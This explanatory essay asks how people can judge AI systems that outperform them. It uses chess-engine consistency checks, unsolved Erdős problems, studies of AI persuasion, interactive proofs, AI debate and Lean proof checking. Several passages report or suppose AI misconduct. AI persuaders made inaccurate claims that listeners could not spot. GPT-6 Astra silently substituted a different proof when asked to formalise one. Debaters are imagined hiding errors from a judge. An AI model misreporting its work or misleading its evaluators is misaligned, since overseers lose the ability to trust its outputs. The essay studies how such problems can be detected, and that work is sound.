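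Researchers first checked for inconsistencies in Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. Leela rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In a position with no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect either side's chances, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, it moved by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. The researchers also compared Leela's ratings before and after its recommended move in 400,000 positions from a database of games. The rating should hardly change, since it already assumes best play, but it moved by more than 0.25 in 0.2% of cases. In one position from a master-level game, playing the recommended move cut Black's estimated chance of winning from 68% to zero, because it let White attack the king.

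A novice can understand these faults, although no grandmaster could beat the program. When Fluri and colleagues let Leela search eight times as many positions, their number fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. In a related experiment, a method that bred difficult positions found up to nine times as many serious faults as picking positions at random.

They then tested two OpenAI models on questions about the future, whose answers nobody yet knows. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

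| What should hold | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong contradictions | GPT-4, strong contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or fall do so, such as the world record for 100 metres | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| The forecasts obey Bayes' rule, which links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A | 68.6% | 58.8% |

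Both models are several generations old, so the figures matter less than the pattern. The newer model did better on every check, but only slightly on the most complicated one. Fluri and colleagues also instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. This reduced its strong contradictions on the first check to 2.9%, but strong contradictions on the rewording check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Training a system to pass one check may therefore not improve its results on the others, and people can write only a limited number of checks.

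The third test was about bail. The right decision is often disputed and sometimes unknowable, since nobody can find out whether a person in jail would have reoffended. Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 suspects, made ten versions of each by changing the number of past crimes or the seriousness of the charge, and had GPT-3.5-turbo decide whether to grant bail. In 78 cases, or 5%, it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. At least one decision in each of those pairs was wrong, whatever one thinks of bail.

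Passing all of these checks wouldn't show that a system is right. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would pass all the chess checks. A forecaster that gave 50% to every yes-or-no question would also pass, since its probabilities for yes and no would add up to 100%, rewording a question wouldn't change its answer, and Bayes' rule holds when every probability in it is the same. A more worrying case is a system with a coherent but mistaken picture of the world, which would give wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

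Failing these checks also doesn't show that a system is worse than people. Leela failed some of them but was still stronger than every human player, and a human judge who sets bail before and after lunch might not do well on the third test. Fluri and colleagues also found that the consistency of different chess programs doesn't necessarily follow their playing strength, so the failure rate is a poor guide to relative strength. People can still use the checks to find particular mistakes by a system they can't match, at least until the mistakes become too rare to find.

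### Problems that nobody has solved

A test made of unsolved problems has no answer key that could contain errors. It also has a human baseline of a kind, because everyone who has tried the problems so far has failed.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published on 1 September, introduced a test made of 68 unsolved problems from the main online catalogue of questions posed or popularised by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The catalogue still had 652 open problems in August, and Thomas Bloom, who runs it, chose the ones he thought hardest and most interesting. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) say in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a leading journal if a person had found it. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in a form that a computer can check. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working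 time.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, Astra brought its total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 in computing. Astra failed 172 times on 56 of the other problems.

One of the five was a question that Erdős first asked in 1931 and later called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of $n$ whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős wanted to know how small the largest number, $N$, can be. Doubling each time gives $N = 2^{n-1}$, which is half of $2^n$, and mathematicians had got this down to about 22% of $2^n$. Erdős conjectured that $N$ can't go below some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however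 small, some set of numbers does better. One successful attempt cost $405.

By 29 October, people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that when a company publishes only its successes, others can't tell how often it failed. Because this list was fixed in advance, readers can at least see that 51 of its problems remain unsolved. They can't see how many of those OpenAI's model had tried, or at what cost, so the 17 solutions are not a score that can fairly be compared with Astra's two.

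Astra scored only 3%, but no mathematician had ever solved any of the problems. This doesn't make Astra a better mathematician than all of them, because Bloom picked problems that people had failed to solve and left out the thousands they had solved. The ARC-AGI puzzles have the opposite bias, in favour of people. A machine with unusual strengths could solve a few famous problems and still be worse than a good professor at most of mathematics. Still, Astra did better than any mathematician on the few problems it solved, and people were able to recognise that it had.

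The significance of an AI solving an open problem depends on how hard people had tried to solve it. Bloom has criticised earlier claims based on his catalogue, because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and the solutions were simple variations on known methods. For this list he mostly chose problems that had received a lot of attention over several decades. He and Adamczewski admit that some may still have surprisingly simple solutions, and that experts need time to judge whether a proof contains a new idea or a neat rearrangement of old ones.

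Earlier tests with unsolved problems had a flaw similar to the one with answer keys. They used problems whose solution is an object that a program can check, such as a particular network of points and lines. If no such object exists, the problem can't be solved, and Epoch estimated that this was true of 10% to 40% of the problems in one of its sets. In July 2026, Epoch also removed two problems because its programs might have rejected correct solutions. The Erdős test avoids most of this trouble by accepting disproofs, but a conjecture that can't be proved or disproved would still be impossible to solve.

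The test may also underrate a model that finds a proof but can't write it in the required form. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's questions in 2026, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long, and a computer-checkable version was 1.2 million lines long. Luck also affects the results, since Astra solved two of its five problems in only one attempt out of three. Even a sound test gives only a lower bound on ability, because a system may not show everything it can do.

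Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures the ability to solve problems but not to find them. Mathematicians admired Erdős as much for his questions as for his theorems. Another mathematician, Daniel Litt, has written that in his own work, discovering what the crucial steps should say is often much harder than proving them. Good questions can't be checked against an answer key or ranked through head-to-head matches, so mathematicians have to judge them for themselves.

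## Whether a weaker judge can recognise a stronger mind

People have to judge essays, like mathematical questions, by their own opinion. If a machine did such work much better than people, they would have to use the abilities in which it surpassed them to recognise that it was better.

### Looking up the scale

Paul Graham, a programmer and essayist, described this difficulty in *Beating the Averages* (2001). He imagines a programmer who works in a language called Blub, which is neither the weakest language nor the most powerful. The programmer can tell that weaker languages are weaker because each lacks some feature he is used to. Blub is good enough for him because he thinks in it, and he doesn't realise when another language is more powerful. As Graham puts it in *Hackers & Painters* (2004), he sees "merely weird languages", about as powerful as Blub but with some "hairy stuff" added.

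People often illustrate the problem with a dog and its owner. The dog knows that its owner controls the food, but it has no idea that she is better at algebra, and when she spends an hour on her tax return, she seems to the dog to be doing much the same as nothing. People would supposedly understand a sufficiently advanced machine no better than the dog understands its owner.

Both comparisons rest on the same argument.

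1. To see that someone is better at a task, a judge must see what makes her work better.
2. Seeing this takes the ability that the weaker judge lacks.
3. Therefore the weaker judge can't see that she is better.

The first premise, which usually goes unstated, is false. Someone who knows nothing about locks can see which of two locksmiths opens the door first. The Blub programmer could likewise recruit twenty teams to write the same program, assign half to each language at random, and see which half finished sooner. He would then know which language was better for that job without knowing why.

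According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Graham (programmer)*, Graham concluded that only those who understand the most powerful language can see *all* the differences in power between languages. This is narrower than the argument people build on it, because a weaker programmer might still see that there is a difference. Graham also assumes that languages lie on a single scale of power, much as the linear model of intelligence puts all minds on one line.

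### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in *Belief in Intelligence* how a weak chess player can know that someone else is strong. Suppose Garry Kasparov plays Mr G, a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart. He would predict each man's next move by looking for the best move he could find himself, so he would make the same prediction for both. When he says he believes Kasparov is better, he means that he expects Kasparov to win the game.

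He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend who lives in a city he doesn't know. He can't tell whether the friend will turn left or right at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI theory website Arbital, describes how an observer can become less sure of a player's moves but surer of the result as the player gets stronger. The term comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about the first person with artificially heightened intelligence. An editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author who knew exactly what such a character would do would have to be as intelligent as the character. Similarly, anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play chess as well as Deep Blue.

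To show that these are separate beliefs, the article describes a second, hypothetical machine called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is. RandomBlue picks its move at random, with those probabilities. She therefore makes the same predictions about the next move for both machines, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. She should also react differently to surprises. If Deep Blue plays a move she thought unlikely, the move is probably better than she realised and her prospects are worse than she thought, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

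This helps only an observer who knows which kind of machine she is facing. If Deep Blue's odd move was random, Kasparov may have faced both kinds in one match without knowing it.

An observer who can't judge the moves has to rely on results. Suppose she wants to know whether Anna is Ben's equal at chess, and so wins half their games, or much stronger, and so wins 90% (ignoring draws). If she would expect the same moves from Anna either way, watching a move tells her nothing. But a win is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, times as likely if Anna is much stronger. After ten wins in a row, the odds that Anna is much stronger have risen by a factor of

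$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^{10} \approx 357,$$

although the observer may not have understood one of Anna's moves. She only had to recognise checkmate.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, and asked whether gravity is "such a genius". The reader is right that a predictable ending does not prove intelligence. But Kasparov's wins are evidence of ability because his opponents were trying to stop him and most people in his place would have lost.

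Yudkowsky's prediction about the airport depends on his friend wanting to get there, planning well enough and knowing the city. It also depends on Yudkowsky being able to tell an airport from a bus station, which he doesn't mention because it is so easy. A judge therefore needs to know what the other mind is trying to do and to recognise whether it has succeeded. Arbital argues that knowing the ultimate goal isn't always necessary. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that its designers were clever, because such cables carry power efficiently whatever the power is for. But the finder has to know already what makes a good cable, and might mistake a device that worked on unfamiliar principles for scrap.

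The Blub programmer can run a trial because he knows what a finished program is, but the dog can't recognise the outcome of most of what its owner does, such as a tax refund.

### Students who marked better students' tests

The psychologist Richard Nisbett said that the quicker people realised his late colleague Amos Tversky was smarter than they were, the smarter they must be. Kruger and Dunning quote this remark in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), after describing an experiment that tested a similar idea.

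They gave 84 students at Cornell University a 20-question grammar test and asked them to estimate how well they had done. Several weeks later they invited back the students who had scored in the bottom and top quarters. Each was given five other students' tests, chosen so that the scores had the same average and spread as the whole class, and estimated how many answers on each test were correct. The students then looked at their own tests again and re-estimated their percentile, meaning the percentage of classmates they had beaten.

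| | Bottom quarter (17 students) | Top quarter (19 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 9.2 | 16.4 |
| True percentile | 10 | 89 |
| Correlation between the marks they gave and the true scores | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Own estimated percentile before marking | 61 | 70 |
| Own estimated percentile after marking | 65 | 80 |

After seeing other people's answers, the top students realised that most of their classmates had done worse than they had assumed, and raised their own ratings by ten points. The bottom students saw tests that were mostly better than their own but didn't lower their ratings, which rose slightly, by an amount that could have been due to chance.

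Kruger and Dunning explain this by saying that the skill needed to write grammatical English is also needed to recognise it. Suppose a student who answered 9 of the 20 questions correctly marks a perfect test by comparing it with her own answers. She gives it 9 out of 20, because every question she got wrong looks to her like the other student's mistake, and she would give her own test full marks. Few people are this sure of themselves, and the bottom students thought they had got only about 13 questions right, but the example shows how a better performance can look worse.

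The result supports Graham's account of the Blub programmer, but less strongly than it first appears, because a correlation of 0.37 is well above zero. If scores and marks follow bell curves, a marker with that correlation puts the better of two tests first about 62% of the time, compared with about 73% for a marker with a correlation of 0.66. The weaker students could therefore rank other people's tests to some extent, even though they learnt nothing about their own standing. But Kruger and Dunning report one correlation across all five tests, so the weaker students may have been better at spotting very bad tests than at telling good ones from excellent ones, the skill needed to recognise a superior.

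Several weak judges can also do better together than one. If their errors are unrelated, the average mark given by $k$ judges, each with a correlation of $r$, has a correlation with the true scores of

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/k}}.$$

With $r$ at 0.37, five judges together reach about 0.66, as good as one student from the top quarter. People share many mistakes about grammar, so the real gain would be smaller, and no number of judges would correct a mistake they all made.

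### The statistical objection

This paper is famous for the wider claim that the least competent people overrate themselves the most. The website Clearer Thinking refers to a growing literature that challenges this claim. Fortune (2023) explains one criticism using the paper's logic test. The lowest quarter of students got about 10 of 20 questions right and the highest quarter about 17, but both groups guessed that they had got about 14.

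A pattern like this can appear even if nobody has any insight into their own ability. Suppose every student says she did better than 65% of the class. The bottom quarter, whose true average is the 12.5th percentile, then overrates itself by 52.5 points, and the top quarter underrates itself by only 22.5. A general habit of guessing a little above average therefore explains why the bottom group was so much further off than the top group, even if the weakest students are no worse than others at judging themselves. Kruger and Dunning had argued that statistics alone couldn't explain this difference.

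This objection hardly affects the marking experiment. The students estimated other people's scores, and the researchers compared those estimates with the actual scores, so a habit of self-flattery wouldn't make one group's estimates less accurate. The finding that only the top students revised their opinion of themselves is less secure. The groups were small, and everyone who rated themselves a second time had marked the tests first, so the researchers can't be certain that the marking caused the change.

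Another of their experiments is better evidence that competence affects judgement. They gave 140 students ten logic puzzles. Those in the bottom quarter solved 0.3 on average and thought they had solved 5.5. A random half of the students then studied a short lesson on solving such puzzles, while the others spent ten minutes on an unrelated task. Afterwards the students reviewed their own answers and said which they thought were right. In the bottom quarter, students who had taken the lesson judged 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for those who had not. These trained students also lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0.

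So a weak judge can sometimes become a good one in a few minutes. This is encouraging where people lack only a rule that somebody can teach them, but less so if a machine's advantage lies in something that nobody can explain to them or that they couldn't learn.

Kruger and Dunning accepted that weak performers can sometimes recognise greater skill. They doubted that many of their readers would challenge Michael Jordan at basketball. They also described a golfer who watches his partner drive the ball 250 yards down the fairway, then hits his own onto the bonnet of a parked car. He can't fail to notice who is better because he sees where both balls land, whereas the grammar students had no answer key or visible outcome to judge by.

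### Prose, where nothing settles the question

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested how readers compare human and machine prose. Writers with a Master of Fine Arts, the professional degree in creative writing, and language models each produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers saw one human and one machine passage, without being told which was which, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The readers were 28 experts, who had written the human passages but never judged their own, and 516 other people with a college education.

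In one condition, the models received only the instructions given to the human writers. In the other, the researchers first trained ChatGPT further (*fine-tuning*) on the complete works of the author it was to imitate. The table gives the approximate share of pairs in which readers chose the machine's writing. The figures for instructions alone are converted from the study's odds ratios.

| Readers | Instructions only: style | Instructions only: quality | Fine-tuned: style | Fine-tuned: quality |
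|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| Others | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

When the models had only instructions, experts thought the human writers were clearly better, while other readers slightly preferred the machine's writing. If the experts were right, a public vote would have put the machine ahead of professional writers while it was still well behind. The measurement argument implies the opposite failure. General readers chose the machine more often after fine-tuning, so they did notice the improvement, but they couldn't be relied on to say when it had passed the humans.

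One reason to trust the experts is that they agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, their agreement about quality was 0.41 before fine-tuning and 0.67 after it. The other readers scored only 0.08 and 0.12, so one reader's opinion was a poor guide to another's. But the experts' agreement might only show that people who attended similar writing programmes learnt similar tastes, and nothing outside the readers' opinions could show that those tastes are correct.

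The experts may also have recognised a machine's style and marked it down for that, as people do with art labelled as AI. They tended to reject passages that an AI-detection program flagged, while the other readers minded much less. Some of the features that gave these passages away, such as a high density of clichés, were simply bad writing, but Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that such features accounted for only 16% of the connection between being detectable and being disliked. After fine-tuning, the program flagged only 3% of the machine's passages and the experts came to prefer them, so they weren't rejecting everything a machine wrote, at least when its usual style no longer gave it away.

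The models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are old, and a 450-word passage can't show whether a machine can write a novel. The experts' verdict on quality was also close, at 58%. But the study does show that trained readers will sometimes prefer a machine's writing to their peers' in a blind comparison. If a future model wrote much better than these experts, the experts would be in the position general readers are in now, with no better reader to correct them.

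### Results that come too late

Even where there are outcomes to judge by, a judge may have to wait a long time for enough of them. If Anna's true win rate against Ben at chess is 90%, it takes about eight games on average for the evidence to favour "much stronger" over "equal" by 20 to 1. Chess takes unusually few games because a strong player beats a weak one nearly every time.

Suppose an adviser's predictions are right 60% of the time, and a client wants to know whether the adviser is better than a coin toss. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 that she is takes about 150 predictions on average. A weather forecaster who makes one a day would make that many in five months. If a pensions adviser made one prediction at a time and each took ten years to settle, her client would need 1,500 years. She could shorten the wait by making many predictions at once, but they would have to be about separate matters,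 because a single financial crisis could make them all wrong.

People don't always learn from results when they do arrive. Kruger and Dunning were puzzled that their students, after years of marked schoolwork, still misjudged how good they were at grammar and logic. One of their explanations is that failure is easy to excuse. Success usually takes skill, effort and some luck, and lacking any one of them is enough to fail, so a person who fails can blame bad luck. People can also use luck to explain away someone else's success. A client who dislikes the idea that a machine gives better advice than he does can call its first few successes lucky, and for a while there will be too little evidence to prove him wrong.

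### Answers that change the judge's mind

Persuasion does have a quick and visible outcome, which is whether people change their minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used it to compare machines with some of the best human persuaders they could find. Their four experiments involved 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In the experiments on political opinions, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

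| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Members of the public who had done best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 14 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, been paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed how well each of their earlier conversations had worked and what the AI would have said instead. In the first two experiments, no individual had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

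This is a good example of weaker minds recognising a stronger ability. The researchers measured the effect on listeners, which showed that the AI was ahead of a world champion and by how much, without anyone having to judge which of them argued better.

The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it produced far more material. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted most of the differences in persuasiveness between groups, among both humans and machines. The experiment doesn't show that the AI understood the issues or its listeners better than the debaters did.

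The listeners were in a much worse position than the researchers to judge the AI's accuracy. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated with how many of its claims were inaccurate (0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learnt a lot. Because false claims also change minds about as well as true ones, a listener's own change of mind would be poor evidence that the AI was right.

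Length and style can mislead people who rate a machine's answers, but this study shows that such a bias is hard to separate from sound judgement. When the AI had to write shorter, slower messages, listeners' ratings of its arguments fell by about 12 points out of 100. The same models were writing, so in one sense the listeners had underrated an equally able mind. But the shorter conversations contained about 12 factual claims, compared with 37 in the longer ones, and someone who hears a third as many claims may reasonably find the case weaker. Confident wording doesn't explain the AI's success in this study. It used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders did, though it also hedged less, and adjusting for these differences didn't reduce its advantage.

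Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer answers that make many claims, whether or not the claims are true, training will favour models that make many claims. A high rating may then show mainly that the model produces answers that raters like, and the better a model becomes at this, the harder it would be to judge by its ratings.

In another of the experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers raised 6.6 pence more per person than a conversation about something else did, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. Participants also rated the AI higher on all 14 questions about how it had persuaded them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. If so, a judge's opinion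 of an advocate's skill may depend partly on whether the advocate persuaded the judge.

When the researchers contacted participants in the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A judge could therefore escape most of the effect of one conversation by waiting some months to decide, unless she talked to the same chatbot every day. She would probably also have forgotten any true things she had learnt from the conversation.

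The listener heard only one side in all of these conversations. A second AI that was as fast as the first and argued the opposite side could have told her which claims to doubt.

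## Checking answers that the checker could not have found

A listener who can't judge an argument may still be able to check its conclusion. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, and in those cases people can tell that a machine's answers are right even if they could never have found them.

Factoring, which means finding the smaller whole numbers that multiply to give a larger one, is a simple example. To factor 8,051 by hand, someone could divide it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2. The first 22 primes all leave a remainder, and she succeeds with the 23rd, which is 83. Checking the result takes one multiplication. There is also a shortcut, because 8,051 is 49 less than 8,100, so

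$$8051 = 90^2 - 7^2 = (90-7)(90+7) = 83 \times 97.$$

A person who would never have thought of the shortcut can check the answer as easily as the person who did.

The difference in effort between finding a number's factors and checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the school method takes 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in an instant. Nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the two primes from their product.

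A judge can set a problem that she couldn't solve herself. She picks two large primes in private, multiplies them, gives the machine only the product, and asks it to find the primes. She knows the correct answer because she chose the primes. By using longer and longer numbers, she can rank machines that factor far better than she can, but she learns nothing about their other abilities.

Some answers have no quick check. If a machine claims that a delivery firm can serve all its customers with ten vans, it can prove this by producing a working timetable. If it claims that nine vans are too few, there may be no short proof to check, because the claim is about every possible timetable.

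No one knows exactly how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a precise version of the common belief that some puzzles take enormously longer to solve than to check. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. If the disproof is right, solving such puzzles is easier than most experts assumed, though it could still be much harder than checking the answers.

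### Proving a difference that the judge can't see

A judge can sometimes confirm an ability that he lacks. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says one is red and the other green. He suspects she is joking. He shows her one ball in each hand, puts both behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. She has to say whether he swapped them.

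If she sees the difference, she will be right every time. If she sees none, she has to guess, and the chance that she gets 20 rounds right is

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}.$$

The test can also reveal an ability that sometimes fails, because someone who was guessing would get 16 or more of the 20 right only about 0.6% of the time.

If nothing else gives the swaps away, the test proves that his friend can detect some difference between the balls, though it might be a scratch that he hasn't noticed. She could be watching his shoulders, much as the horse Clever Hans watched his questioners, so he should make the swaps behind a screen. Even a perfect test wouldn't tell him what red looks like, which ball is red, or whether her eyesight is better than his in any other way.

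Still, the colour-blind man can confirm her ability without seeing any colour. He only needs to remember whether he swapped the balls.

### Questioning a much stronger mind

Computer scientists call this kind of test an *interactive proof*. A *prover* of unlimited ability tries to convince a *verifier* that a statement is true. The verifier has limited time but can ask questions and make random choices. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true statement, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing her of a false one.

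The second requirement matters most for judging a superior mind, because it holds no matter how superior the prover is. An example with a dishonest prover shows how this is possible.

Suppose a formula has 50 variables, each of which can be 0 or 1. The prover claims to have worked out the formula for every possible setting and added up the results. There are $2^{50}$ settings, more than a thousand trillion, so the verifier can't repeat the sum, though she can easily work out the formula for any one setting. Two variables are enough to show what she does instead. Take

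$$g(x,y) = x + 2y + 4xy.$$

The four settings give 0, 1, 2 and 7, so the true total is 10. The prover claims that it is 12.

1. The verifier asks the prover to add up the two settings of $y$ but leave $x$ open. The honest answer is $6x + 2$.
2. She puts $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ into whatever formula she receives and checks that the results add up to the claimed total. The honest formula gives 2 + 8 = 10, which would expose the lie. The prover therefore has to send a false one, such as $6x + 3$, which gives 3 + 9 = 12.
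3. She picks a random number for $x$, say 5. The false formula gives 33.
4. She works out $g(5,0) + g(5,1)$ herself and gets 5 + 27 = 32, so she knows that the prover lied.

The false formula and the honest one both describe straight lines, and two different straight lines meet in at most one point. The prover escapes detection only if the verifier happens to pick the number where they meet. With 50 variables, the verifier repeats the procedure, fixing one variable each time, so the prover has to defend each lie with another. At the end she works out the value of the original formula once. If she picks from a billion numbers each time, and no variable in the formula multiplies itself, as here, the prover's total chance of escaping is at most 50 in a billion.

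The theorem *IP = PSPACE* shows how far such methods reach. IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof in which the verifier's work grows only moderately with the size of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. The theorem is that the two classes are the same. One problem they include is whether the first player can force a win in a board game that must end within a moderate number of moves. A prover that had worked out perfect play could convince a verifier of the answer without her having to follow every line of play.

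The theorem applies only to questions with an exact mathematical form. The verifier has to carry out her own steps correctly and keep her random choices secret until she uses them. If the prover above had known that she would pick 5, it could have sent a false formula that gave the right value there. The theorem also allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no real machine has, and work that grows "moderately" can still be too much for a person. The theorem shows that a weaker mind can sometimes check a far stronger one, but it doesn't give people a practical way to check the answers to most questions they would want to ask.

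### Setting one machine against another

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way to help a weaker judge. Two AI systems argue for different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person decides which has won. The judge doesn't have to find the flaw in a bad argument, because the other system can win by pointing it out.

Suppose two machines report different results for a calculation of 1,024 steps, which the judge has no time to repeat. She asks each for its result after step 512. If those results match, the machines first diverged in the second half; otherwise, they diverged in the first. Ten such questions narrow the search to a single step, where the machines have the same input but different outputs. She checks that step herself, which is about a thousandth of the work, and the machine that calculated correctly wins.

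In theory, debate between two perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE. A debate is a game in which the players take turns, and the judge only has to rule on the final position.

Real debaters are imperfect, and two of them, such as two copies of one model, could share a mistake that neither points out. A dishonest debater could also offer a very long argument with an error somewhere in it, and an honest opponent might be sure the conclusion was false but unable to find the faulty step.

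A more basic problem is that some disputes never narrow to a question the judge can answer. Two machines that disagree about whether a new prison would reduce crime may end up disagreeing about how many burglars would have moved away anyway, which is a narrower question but no easier for the judge to answer.

She also has to rule on the disputed point and ignore her general impression of the debaters. This is hard if false claims persuade people about as well as true ones, as Hackenburg and colleagues found. An opponent can challenge false claims, but it may also add several dozen of its own claims. Debate therefore helps most when the rules force both sides to narrow the dispute, as the questions about the calculation do.

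### What a proof checker guarantees

In mathematics, a computer can check proofs. Lean is a programming language for writing them. Its core, the *kernel*, accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, earlier theorems and *axioms*, which are statements assumed without proof. The kernel applies the same test whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone understands it.

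Someone can get Lean to accept a faulty proof in several ways, deliberately or by mistake. They can leave a gap and mark it with the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean continue as if the gap were filled. They can also add an axiom. According to Lean's reference manual, a new axiom can make false statements provable, and Lean can't check whether new axioms are consistent. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore asks anyone who claims a proof to show that the code compiles without errors, that the build includes the file with the main theorem, and that the proof uses only the standard axioms.

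A computer can check a formal proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, the natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 because there are no negative natural numbers. Someone trying to prove that a firm never makes a loss might enter its income and costs as natural numbers and state that income minus costs is never below zero. Lean will accept a proof of this even if the firm's costs exceed its income.

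An expert in both the subject and the language therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof, because a theorem that takes a page to state may take a million lines to prove.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The mathematical claims of autumn 2026 tested this method on problems that no person had solved. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real water can't do this, so if the equations allow it, they would no longer describe real water at that point.

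On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents working together found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the official problem offers four routes to the prize, and that the two about breakdown allow an outside force. OpenAI's result therefore counts as an answer, though it left open what happens without a force.

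Mathematicians were impressed but careful. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave them confidence in the result, but added "if the result holds up to further scrutiny". The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the announcement a milestone and said that the problem "may finally have been resolved". The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised a "deliberately unhurried" review. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years, so it could not award the prize before September 2028. OpenAI said that it didn't intend to claim the prize.

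OpenAI had published the Lean files, so anyone could easily check them, but publication gives no assurance until somebody does. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports finding no announcement by 20 September that anyone outside the company had compiled the files, looked for added axioms and confirmed that the formal statements matched the official ones.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof with its Lean proof and finds that they differ. In one place, the written proof limits the size of a quantity using four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. In another, the Lean proof establishes a different limit on size by a different argument.

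They show how this can happen with a school-level example. The polynomial $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof of this that relied on the wrong factors, $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without saying so. Lean correctly accepted the resulting proof, but a reader who took this as confirmation of the original proof would have been mistaken.

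Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean check supports the theorem, but that OpenAI's written proof still needs ordinary review. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the official problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is less of a problem for formal proof than it sounds, because the result covers every ambiguous text anyone could write, whereas someone who wants to know whether a particular theorem is true only has to settle the meaning of one statement.

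### Hundreds of results at once

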